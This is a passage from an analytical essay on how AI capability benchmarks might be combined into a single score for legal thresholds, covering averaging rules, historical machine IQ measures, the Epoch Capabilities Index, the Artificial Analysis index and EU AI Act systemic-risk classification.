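| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

No model's three means differ by more than 0.14. The researchers tried thresholds from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and at each one the three means put the same models in the category. They concluded that the arithmetic mean may be a reasonable choice because it is the simplest.

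The threshold mattered far more. Eight of the 15 models reach 3.5, four reach 4.0 and only o1 reaches 4.5. The study favours a value around 4.0 because it fits the models people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's averages run from 3.84 to 3.90, so it would narrowly miss a threshold of 4.0. A legal category meant to include it would need either a lower threshold or some room for judgement near the line.

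The study also replaced the average with a count of how many abilities reach the threshold. For this test, it split two of the four domains in half, giving six abilities, and varied the required number from one to six. Requiring all six admitted only models with uniform abilities, and the number admitted fell quickly as the threshold rose. Slightly changing the required number changed whether many models qualified. The study suggests requiring about three domains out of four, since even the best models are sometimes weak in one.

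The finding that the choice of mean hardly matters holds for these 15 models, but it doesn't carry over to an index of dangers. The four domains are broad abilities, and the stronger models in the sample were fairly good at all of them. The choice would matter much more for a model like B, which has an outstanding result on one narrow test.

Fourati averaged less even results in different ways, using scores that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had published for two OpenAI models in ten cognitive domains. On the arithmetic mean, GPT-5 scored 58 per cent and the older GPT-4 scored 27. On the geometric mean they scored 16 and 0, and on the harmonic mean both scored 0. GPT-5 dropped so far mainly because it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

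A single zero makes a geometric mean zero. GPT-5 gets 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks so that the formula still works. With a hundredth instead, the score would have been about 40. A regulator would have to write a replacement value like this into its rule, and for a model with a zero, that value could affect the score more than any of the weights.

Fourati proposes averaging the scores over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent and GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent. This avoids relying on a single exponent, but someone still has to choose the range.

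### The case for allowing offsetting

Fourati argues against letting strengths offset weaknesses too freely, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning relies on working memory, for example, so a severe weakness there can hold back the whole system. This argument is persuasive when one ability is a bottleneck, but a system can often work around a weakness. Burden and colleagues point out that a calculator can make up for poor arithmetic and a web search can supply missing information. A rule that required a minimum score in unaided arithmetic would reject a system that is poor at arithmetic even if it always had a calculator.

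UNDP's index similarly allows full offsetting within education but limits it between education, health and income. Its education component is the arithmetic mean of how long children can expect to spend in school and how long adults spent there. UNDP explains that perfect substitution "seems to be right" here because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are very eager to get all their children into school. An AI regulator could do the same by averaging several tests of one ability and then applying a stricter rule across abilities.

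Another argument for offsetting is statistical. All test results contain some error, so a rule that requires a pass on every test gives a fit system more chances to fail by bad luck. Suppose a system's true level is 65 on each of four tests, the required minimum is 60, and the error on each test is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The system has about an 11 per cent chance of falling below 60 on any one test, and a 36 per cent chance of doing so on at least one of the four. If the rule used the average instead, the errors would partly cancel. The error in the average would have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the system would fail less than 1 per cent of the time.

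When a system must pass every test, adding tests makes a fit system more likely to be rejected. If it has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, it will be rejected 19 per cent of the time with four tests and 64 per cent of the time with twenty. Longer tests help because they reduce the error on each one. Allowing retakes also helps, but it gives unfit systems more chances to pass by luck. Averaging the scores reduces error much less when the tests share a source of error, such as one faulty grading program that marks all four.

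This argument is strongest when the tests all measure much the same thing, or when a weakness on one does little harm. It is much weaker when a low result could mean that patients get the wrong dose. A precise average can hide that result, so a regulator would do better to improve the dosing test than to let a high letter-writing score offset a low dosing score.

An any-part rule has the opposite problem. With the same errors, a model whose true level is 55 on all four tests has a 36 per cent chance of crossing a line of 60 on at least one of them by luck. That does little harm if the rule is only a screen, but if it triggers licensing, the developer would need a licence because of a measurement error.

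## What did earlier machine intelligence quotients measure?

Engineers and computer scientists have been trying to give machines a single intelligence score since at least the 1990s. They mostly wanted to compare products or research systems, but they had to choose components, weights and an aggregation rule, just as a regulator would.

### Washing machines and control rooms

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic (reasoning in which a statement can be partly true), was an early promoter of the "machine intelligence quotient", or MIQ. He described it as "basically a measure of user-friendliness". In March 1994 he told Woehr, in *Lotfi Visions Part 1*, that a standards committee should set the criteria. He had registered MIQ as a trademark and expected *Consumer Reports* to print an MIQ column in its reviews of washing machines.

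Zadeh later gave the machine intelligence quotient (MIQ) a much broader meaning than ease of use. Rudas (1998), in *Intelligent Engineering Systems*, cites Zadeh's definition of MIQ as a measure of the intelligence of man-made systems, with dimensions such as planning, learning, speech recognition and diagnostics. A washing machine can be very easy to use without being able to plan anything, so the two meanings could rank the same products differently.

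Zeungnam Bien and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology measured the machine intelligence quotient (MIQ) of a washing machine in a 1998 LG-sponsored study, according to Improbable Research's *Taking the MIQ to new levels* (2013). Bien's group published a fuller method in 2002. They looked for characteristics that supposedly intelligent products shared, rated products on them, and combined the ratings using two formulas called fuzzy integrals.

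Instead of one weight for each component, a fuzzy integral has one for every possible group of components, so its designer can specify that two abilities are worth more together than apart, or that they overlap. For two components, the version known as the Choquet integral is:

Score = lower rating + (higher rating − lower rating) × weight of the higher-rated component alone

Suppose a machine gets 0.8 for learning and 0.4 for communication. With equal weights, the average is 0.6. If each ability is worth 0.3 without the other, the Choquet score is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.52. If the two abilities largely overlap and each is worth 0.7 alone, the score is 0.68. The other version, the Sugeno integral, replaces multiplication and addition with minimums and maximums, and gives 0.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

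This formula neatly handles both double counting and offsetting, but it greatly increases the number of weights that somebody has to justify. Three components need six weights, and ten need 1,022.

Park, Kim and Lim (2001), in *Measuring the machine intelligence quotient (MIQ) of human-machine cooperative systems*, used the same name for a different quantity, which was the machine's share of the work of controlling a system. Ozkul and Genc (2011), in *Development of Cost Adjusted MIQ Concept for Measuring Intelligence Value of Systems*, explain the method. Someone lists the control tasks, estimates how difficult each one is, and records whether the machine or the operator does it. Then:

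MIQ = difficulty of all control tasks − difficulty of the operator's tasks − effort of passing information between operator and machine

Running a boiler might involve four tasks: lighting the pilot (difficulty 3), adjusting the valves (4), watching the temperature (5) and choosing the temperature (1). If the owner does all four, the boiler's MIQ is 0. If the boiler does everything except choose the temperature, and entering the choice adds 0.1 to the owner's share, its MIQ is 13 − 1 − 0.1, or 11.9.

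The weights here are the difficulty estimates, which Ozkul and Genc acknowledge are subjective. The formula also has no term for how well the machine does its tasks, which is a bigger problem for licensing. If an engineer transfers a task from the operator to the machine, the MIQ normally rises even if the machine does the task badly. Using this MIQ to decide how much authority a system should have would be circular, because the score mostly measures how much it already has.

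Park and colleagues applied their method to a nuclear power plant, where an operator shares control with automated systems. Ozkul and Genc proposed using it to help buy equipment. They divided a system's cost by what its buyer thought its MIQ was worth.

### Search engines and schoolchildren

In *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model*, the Chinese researchers Liu and Shi (2015) compared 50 search engines with people aged 6, 12 and 18 on 15 abilities. Experts set the weights by the Delphi method, in which a panel typically answers in several rounds and sees a summary of the other answers between rounds. The experts gave 10 per cent to acquiring knowledge, 15 to mastering it, 65 to "innovation" (including association, guessing and storytelling) and 10 to expressing the results.

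Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, added results from 2016:

| | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 18 | 97 | |
| People aged 12 | 84.5 | |
| People aged 6 | 55.5 | |
| Google | 26.5 | 47.28 |
| Baidu | 23.5 | 32.92 |
| Bing | 13.5 | 31.98 |
| Siri | | 23.94 |

In the 2014 tests, the search engines matched or beat the people at general knowledge, calculation and translation, but scored almost nothing for innovation. The large gap between Google and a six-year-old therefore owed a lot to the experts' decision to give innovation 65 per cent. Suppose a search engine gets full marks for mastering knowledge, half marks for acquiring and expressing it, and zero for innovation. It scores 25 with the experts' weights and 50 if the four categories count equally. (The children's scores would change as well.)

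Small differences between the machines also meant very little. Each ability had only four questions. Association had a weight of 12 per cent, so one correct answer on it added 3 points to the total, as much as Google's lead over Baidu in 2014.

Liu and colleagues also sorted systems into seven grades by features such as whether they could add to their knowledge, share it with other systems and create something new. They put AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in the third grade with home computers and mobile phones, two grades below humans. AlphaGo's exceptional skill could not make up for its supposed lack of creativity, so the grades worked like a rule that requires a system to pass every part.

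### A simple program that passed IQ tests

Liu's group wrote its own test, but other researchers tried tests designed for people. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that identified the type of question from keywords and applied a fixed rule. Given a number sequence, for example, it checked whether each number came from adding a constant to the previous number or multiplying the previous number by a constant. The program averaged 96.27 on 12 IQ tests, close to the human average of about 100.

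The researchers helped the program by reformatting most of the questions before entering them and by giving it the average mark for guessing on questions they could not represent to it, such as picture puzzles. For a question with four options, that is a quarter of a mark. The program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and it did much better on mathematics and patterns than on general knowledge and language.

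Despite these caveats, the experiment is good evidence that an IQ score means something different for a machine. A person with an IQ of 96 can probably work out how far Joe is from home after he walks three blocks east and four south, but the program could not attempt such questions.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain why. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. This is what lets a short test indicate a wide range of abilities. But a correlation requires a population, and it is unclear what the population of machines would be. A programmer can write a machine that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones, so the difficulty of a question for people says little about its difficulty for machines. Nobody knows whether machines have a *g* factor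 at all. (Current scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index also depend on which models their builders compare.)

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that if testers responded by selecting only questions that are hard for machines, the test would become a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to tell people from bots. Testers would have to keep replacing the questions as machines improved, and the score would measure how human-like a machine was instead of how intelligent it was.

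They preferred to derive the difficulty of a question mathematically. Hernández-Orallo had already helped design a test of this kind in the 1990s, using letter sequences whose difficulty depended on the number of instructions in the shortest program that could produce them. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the 960-line program did slightly better than people on this test too. The test was therefore not a valid measure of general intelligence in machines, even though the difficulty of each question was known exactly.

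### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a mathematical score that would apply to any machine. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is any task or game that responds with information and rewards. The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

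The sum covers every environment μ that a computer can simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and at 20 bits the weight is about one in a million.

Simple environments therefore dominate the score. Legg and Hutter justified this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This criticism seems right, at least for a score with legal force, because a preference for simple explanations is no reason to care more about simple tasks than complicated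 ones. An environment that takes 30 more bits to describe than another gets about a billionth of the weight, even if it realistically simulates an attack on a power grid.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it as follows:

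1. Generate a random program in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for random numbers.
2. Use the program as an environment. On each turn, the agent acts and the program returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100.
3. Discard the program if it takes more than 1,000 computation steps in a turn.
4. Run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.
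5. Repeat with many programs and average the agent's total rewards.

The method needs no explicit weights because each extra bit in a program halves its chance of being drawn. Legg and Veness used it to compare several artificial agents. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient because people associate "IQ" with intelligence, though they admitted that it isn't a quotient.

### The choice of reference machine

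The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language affects how much weight each environment gets. In theory, the language belongs to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Veness give the example of a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists. Environments based on lists would have short programs and therefore large weights. If the machine resembled Prolog, a language built around logical rules, environments with logical rules would get larger weights.

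The choice of machine is fairly harmless for some purposes. Switching machines changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which adds only a limited number of errors when a program predicts a sequence. But a 10-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a reference machine can be chosen to give 99.9 per cent of the total weight to a single environment. In that environment, an agent gets the full reward forever if its first move is left and nothing if its first move is right. On a scale from 0 to 1, every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, so their abilities in all other environments hardly affect their scores.

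Hutter's agent AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. Leike and Hutter proved that with a different machine it can get close to the lowest possible score. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum if the test uses a suitable reference machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

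The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and a sensible designer wouldn't choose them. Legg and Veness had expected an ordinary reference machine to affect the results without making the test useless, and Leike and Hutter's proofs don't rule this out. But nobody has found a natural reference machine that would settle the question. One possible safeguard is to allow only machines that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, though Leike and Hutter point out that somebody would still have to choose the standard.

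Legg and Hutter included every environment that a computer can simulate, but their ranking still depended on how those environments were weighted. Mathematics is no more likely to give a regulator neutral weights for a dozen benchmarks. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine could instead make each challenge as likely in the test as it is in the real world. That is a reasonable aim, but it requires evidence of how common each challenge is.

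### What people used the scores for

None of these works reports that a government or employer used a score to license a machine, approve its release or give it more authority. The closest to a legal threshold is Dobrev's proposal to count a program as AI if its IQ exceeds a chosen value, by analogy with university admission tests. Passing that threshold would classify the program as AI without giving it permission to do anything. The search-engine scores reached the public as a product ranking, as in Feldman's *Study Ranks Google as Most Intelligent AI* (2017).

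The lack of official use is only weak evidence against a licensing score, since few people saw any need to license washing machines or search engines. The engineers also never agreed on what to measure, which is stronger evidence. Improbable Research noted that the industry still had no standard MIQ test fifteen years after the washing machine study, and suggested that one reason might be the lack of an average machine to give a score of 100.

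Liu's group eventually stopped using one score for everything. *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (2017) proposed a General IQ for comparing machines with people, a Service IQ for judging how well a product serves its users, and a Value IQ, which is the Service IQ divided by the price. It also revised the General IQ to include abilities such as telling friends from enemies and disguising true intentions. It put obeying the law and protecting people in dangerous situations in the Service IQ. A regulator that relied on the General IQ to give a system authority would therefore reward it for being able to hide its intentions, without learning whether it obeyed the law.

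## How do current AI indices reach one number?

Published results now cover hundreds of language models on dozens of benchmarks, so index builders can compare models with one another, much as an exam board compares students who sat different papers. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the older method of averaging a short list of tests, with weights it has chosen.

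### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks can distinguish the best models for only a few months or years before they saturate, meaning that those models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines benchmarks of very different difficulty into one scale to study progress over longer periods. The ECI applies this approach to data that Epoch keeps up to date.

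Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them with a logistic function, which gives an S-shaped curve:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and 59 per cent on WeirdML. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model's ECI must rise by about 13 points for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML.

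A program estimates all these values together by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published results. This puts even models that never took the same test on one scale.

Suppose model X took only an easy test, model Y took only a hard one, and both scored 50 per cent. A third model took both tests and scored 73 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's. The hard test is 20 points harder, so Y is 20 points more capable than X. The real data contain many such links, but Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

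Benchmark results determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks, so adding 50 to every capability and difficulty score would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It now estimates a range of plausible values for every other model and publishes their average with a 90 per cent interval. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that the index began with nearly 40 benchmarks. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI put the number at over 50.

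Each benchmark's weight is calculated from the models' results, not set by hand. A benchmark counts for more if its results separate models clearly, and for very little if nearly every model passes or fails it, a drawback shared with principal component analysis. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, which is a serious limitation if the index is used to assess hazards. Epoch also publishes a Cyber ECI, which includes many cyber benchmarks that are not in the general index.

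### Indices with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories:

| Category | Tests and their weights in the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
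| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The aggregation rule is a weighted arithmetic mean, so a high score in one category can fully offset a low score in another. For example, Mistral Large 4 had a total score of 26.0 in early November, but its category scores ranged from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work (Raschka, 2026).

Some of the tests are much stricter than the index. In AutomationBench-AA, a model carries out office tasks in simulated business software and scores zero on any task in which it breaks a rule.

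Converting results to a common scale involves more choices. For AA-Briefcase, AI judges compare pieces of work in pairs, and their verdicts contribute to an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so an extra 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. A different divisor would change how much the test actually affects the index.

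The company also publishes indices for particular professions. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* says that each index weights capabilities by how often they appear in real tasks in the field. The finance and accounting index gives 30 per cent to multi-step work with tools and 25 per cent to business knowledge. This is close to the method suggested above for a hospital, and a much better starting point for judging competence than a general index.

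*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores models on ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and auditory processing. Each counts for 10 per cent, and 100 per cent represents the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This gives the score a clearer meaning than the ECI, where 150 is just GPT-5's score. But no ability can add more than 10 points, so a model that far exceeds any person at one thing gets little or no extra credit for it. That cap suits a definition of human-level intelligence, but it makes the score less useful to a regulator looking for dangerous abilities, which might start to matter just where the scale stops.

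### Models that two indices rank differently

Four models released in 2026 show how much the choice of index can matter. The ECI figures come from Epoch AI's September 1 data, and the others come from version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, as reported in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and July (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Model | ECI (90% interval) | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
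| GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 (153.8–158.6) | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 46 |
| Grok 4.5 | 153.9 (152.4–155.9) | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 51 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2 on the ECI but lowest of the three on the Artificial Analysis index. A threshold of 154 on the ECI would cover Gemini and exempt Grok, while a threshold of 50 on the Artificial Analysis index would do the reverse.

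The ECI intervals overlap, so Epoch's data don't firmly put Gemini ahead. Still, the eight-point gap on the other index is hard to dismiss. One likely reason for the gap is that version 4.1 gave half its weight to three tests of agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Both orderings are defensible summaries of the evidence, and lawmakers would have to choose one.

### Is there one ability to measure?

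Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't cleanly capture what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity, and it worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, their formula explained 71 per cent of the variation in scores on average. Their capability estimates also explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the "time horizon", a measure from the research group METR of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62 per cent.

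Factor studies had already found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor and a smaller one that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

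These results predate models trained to reason at length before answering. They also depend on which models the researchers included, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had warned. If many of the 591 models were variants of a few originals, the analysis would count them separately even though they added little independent evidence.

The ECI's prediction errors suggest that benchmarks measure more than one ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch later looked for a second dimension in benchmark results and named it "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

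Including people strengthens the case for measuring several abilities. Most people find ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of postgraduate science questions, whereas many AI models do the opposite. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch therefore extended the statistical model to four abilities, which they labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The extended version predicted scores left out of the fitting data far better than a one-dimensional version did. In its estimates, the best AI models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge but below most human groups on fluid intelligence.

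However, the four abilities depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. The researchers had results for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and at first repeated runs found different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

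A single number is still a reasonable way to describe broad progress, but it justifies a legal category less well, because that category may depend mainly on the second or third dimension.

### Does a fixed threshold keep its meaning?

If a regulator had written a threshold of 55 on the Artificial Analysis index into a rule in the summer of 2026, it would have had a problem by October. The summer scores below are from version 4.1 and a minor update, 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August. The later scores are from the company's announcement of version 4.3, archived by The Code.

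| Model | Summer 2026 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 53 |

The first three models would have crossed the threshold in the summer and dropped back under it when the tests changed. The two newer models, which led the updated index, would never have crossed it.

There are good reasons to replace tests, but the turnover is fast. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench in June because it no longer distinguished the best models. VentureBeat reported that an earlier overhaul dropped three benchmarks that AI companies often cited in their marketing. Version 5.0.1 no longer includes tests that made up 54 per cent of the index in June.

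A regulator could write one version of the index into law and keep it. The threshold would stay fixed, but the tests would saturate and the index would gradually stop separating strong models from stronger ones. If the law instead followed each new version, a private company would change the legal threshold whenever it updated its index. The regulator could also run old models on the new tests and convert the threshold, but this would require more testing and lead to disputes over the conversion.

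The ECI handles new tests better, because a harder benchmark gets a higher difficulty and doesn't automatically lower every score. But each refit can move old scores, even for models with no new results. Between two of Epoch's fits in 2026, Meta's Muse Spark dropped from 154.6 to 152.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro went from slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 to slightly behind it. Epoch also says it may revisit the two anchor points that set the scale. The original paper used a different scale, on which GPT-5 had a capability of about 2.6.

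An index score depends on the data as much as on the formula. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for internal use and added many benchmarks, and the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If a rule specified only "an ECI of 155", a developer and a regulator could calculate different numbers in good faith.

Even on a perfectly stable scale, a fixed threshold covers more models as capabilities improve. In June 2024, a threshold at an ECI of 130 would have covered only the most capable model in Epoch AI's data. Every 2026 release on Epoch's September list scores above 142. The threshold should cover all of these models if a score of 130 marks a real danger, but if the aim was to regulate the frontier, someone would have to keep raising it, since the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

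### Test settings and computing power

A score describes a model under particular conditions. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write answers up to the maximum length their developers allow, and its June score for Claude Fable 5 came from running it with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback. That combination cost $3.25 per task, compared with $0.99 for GPT-5.5 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A tighter budget could change the scores and possibly the ranking.

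An older version of the ECI scored each setting separately and gave GPT-5 mini 142.0 with medium reasoning effort. Epoch AI now publishes one score per model, and GPT-5 mini's is 145.9. Some of the difference may come from refitting, but it shows why a rule has to specify whether it applies to a model's best setting or its usual one. A rule that uses the score to judge hazard needs the best setting a determined user could reach, while one that uses it to judge competence needs the setting the workplace will pay for.

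Researchers often leave out details of how they tested a model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2 per cent of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They also cite METR's finding that, on certain agentic tasks, the method testers used to draw out a model's abilities affected performance much more than the model version did. A regulator could not safely build a licensing score from results like these without rerunning many of the tests.

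### Unequal intervals

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This follows from the choice of a logistic curve, under which a rise from 50 to 73 per cent on any benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88 per cent on that benchmark. Another S-shaped curve might fit the results about as well but space the models differently.

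Equal gains in ECI also don't have equal effects in the world. When the index began, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 10-point gain meant tasks about four times as long.

This matters a lot for a rule that uses differences in score, such as one requiring a new review whenever a model gains 5 points on its predecessor. It matters less for a simple threshold, which depends only on the models around it being in the right order.

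### The error band near a threshold

If the regulator set the licensing threshold at an ECI of 155 and used Epoch's September data, GPT-5.2 Pro would need a licence with a score of 155.07, but Claude Opus 4.6 would not with 154.98. Their 90 per cent intervals are nearly the same, at 153.0 to 157.2 and 153.3 to 156.6 respectively.

Twenty models on the list score 155 or more, but only nine have intervals entirely above that line. Another twelve score below 155 but have intervals that extend past it. The regulator would therefore cover nine models if it required the whole interval to be above the line, 20 if it used the central score, and 32 if it included every model that might plausibly be above the line. The cautious choice is the group of 32 if the score is used to identify hazards, and the group of nine if it is used to establish competence.

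The largest group would include some odd cases, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has a central score of only 143.8 but an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. More testing would probably show whether it belongs above or below the threshold, so its wide interval is a reason to order more tests rather than demand a licence.

The width of these intervals depends on how Epoch AI calculates them. In the earlier fit, GPT-5.5 Pro's interval was about 12 points wide and GPT-5's was 9. In September, GPT-5.5 Pro's was about 6 points wide and GPT-5 had none, because Epoch now treats both anchor models, including GPT-5, as exact and measures every other model relative to them. At the frontier's recent pace, 6 points is about five months of progress. Even the wider intervals leave out some uncertainty, such as whether Epoch chose the right benchmarks and whether one ability is enough to describe a model.

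## Could the EU classify models by a composite benchmark score?

The EU could use a composite score to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of these models, who must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers don't need a licence, so the score would only determine which models the duties cover, which is a hazard use. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out such a score for the Joint Research Centre, with an equation and an example threshold.

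### What Article 51 allows

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a Commission page showing the law as of 27 July 2026, gives two routes to systemic-risk status. A model qualifies under the first if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. Under the second, the Commission designates a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

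Before designating a model, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act: the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results and other evaluations, market reach, and number of users. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so a composite score could support a designation but shouldn't decide it alone.

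The first route leaves more room for a score. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. It does so through delegated acts, which are rules the law empowers it to make, so a benchmark threshold could gain legal force without a new law. However, Recital 111 sets the demanding standard that the benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

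The recital also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore stop qualifying just because other models have improved.

### Six benchmarks and one equation

Hobbhahn and colleagues build on a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that three principal components explained 97 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark results. The proposal uses only the first, which it treats as a measure of general capability. It suggests six benchmarks:

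- MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, hard questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH level 5, the hardest of five levels in a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, a set of fairly simple coding problems
- SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents, cut from 500 tasks to 50 to save money
- MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, also in a shortened version

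They want the benchmarks to be public, widely accepted and diverse. As a rough guide, a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

For their example they ran only the first four, on 33 models, and estimated a small number of missing results from the rest of the data. They then subtracted each benchmark's average, divided by its spread and calculated the first principal component. The four standardised results received nearly equal weights: 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 each for GPQA-diamond and MATH, and 0.233 for HumanEval. Converted back to the original results, with 1 standing for full marks, the equation is:

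Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A point on GPQA-diamond therefore counts about 1.65 times as much as a point on HumanEval, mostly because the models' GPQA results varied less. The constant at the end only shifts the scores so that their average is zero.

The threshold is the score of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of model to the regulator and arbitrarily use GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. (With the rounded coefficients above, GPT-4o gets 0.98 and misses its own threshold, so a legal version would have to fix the number of decimal places.)

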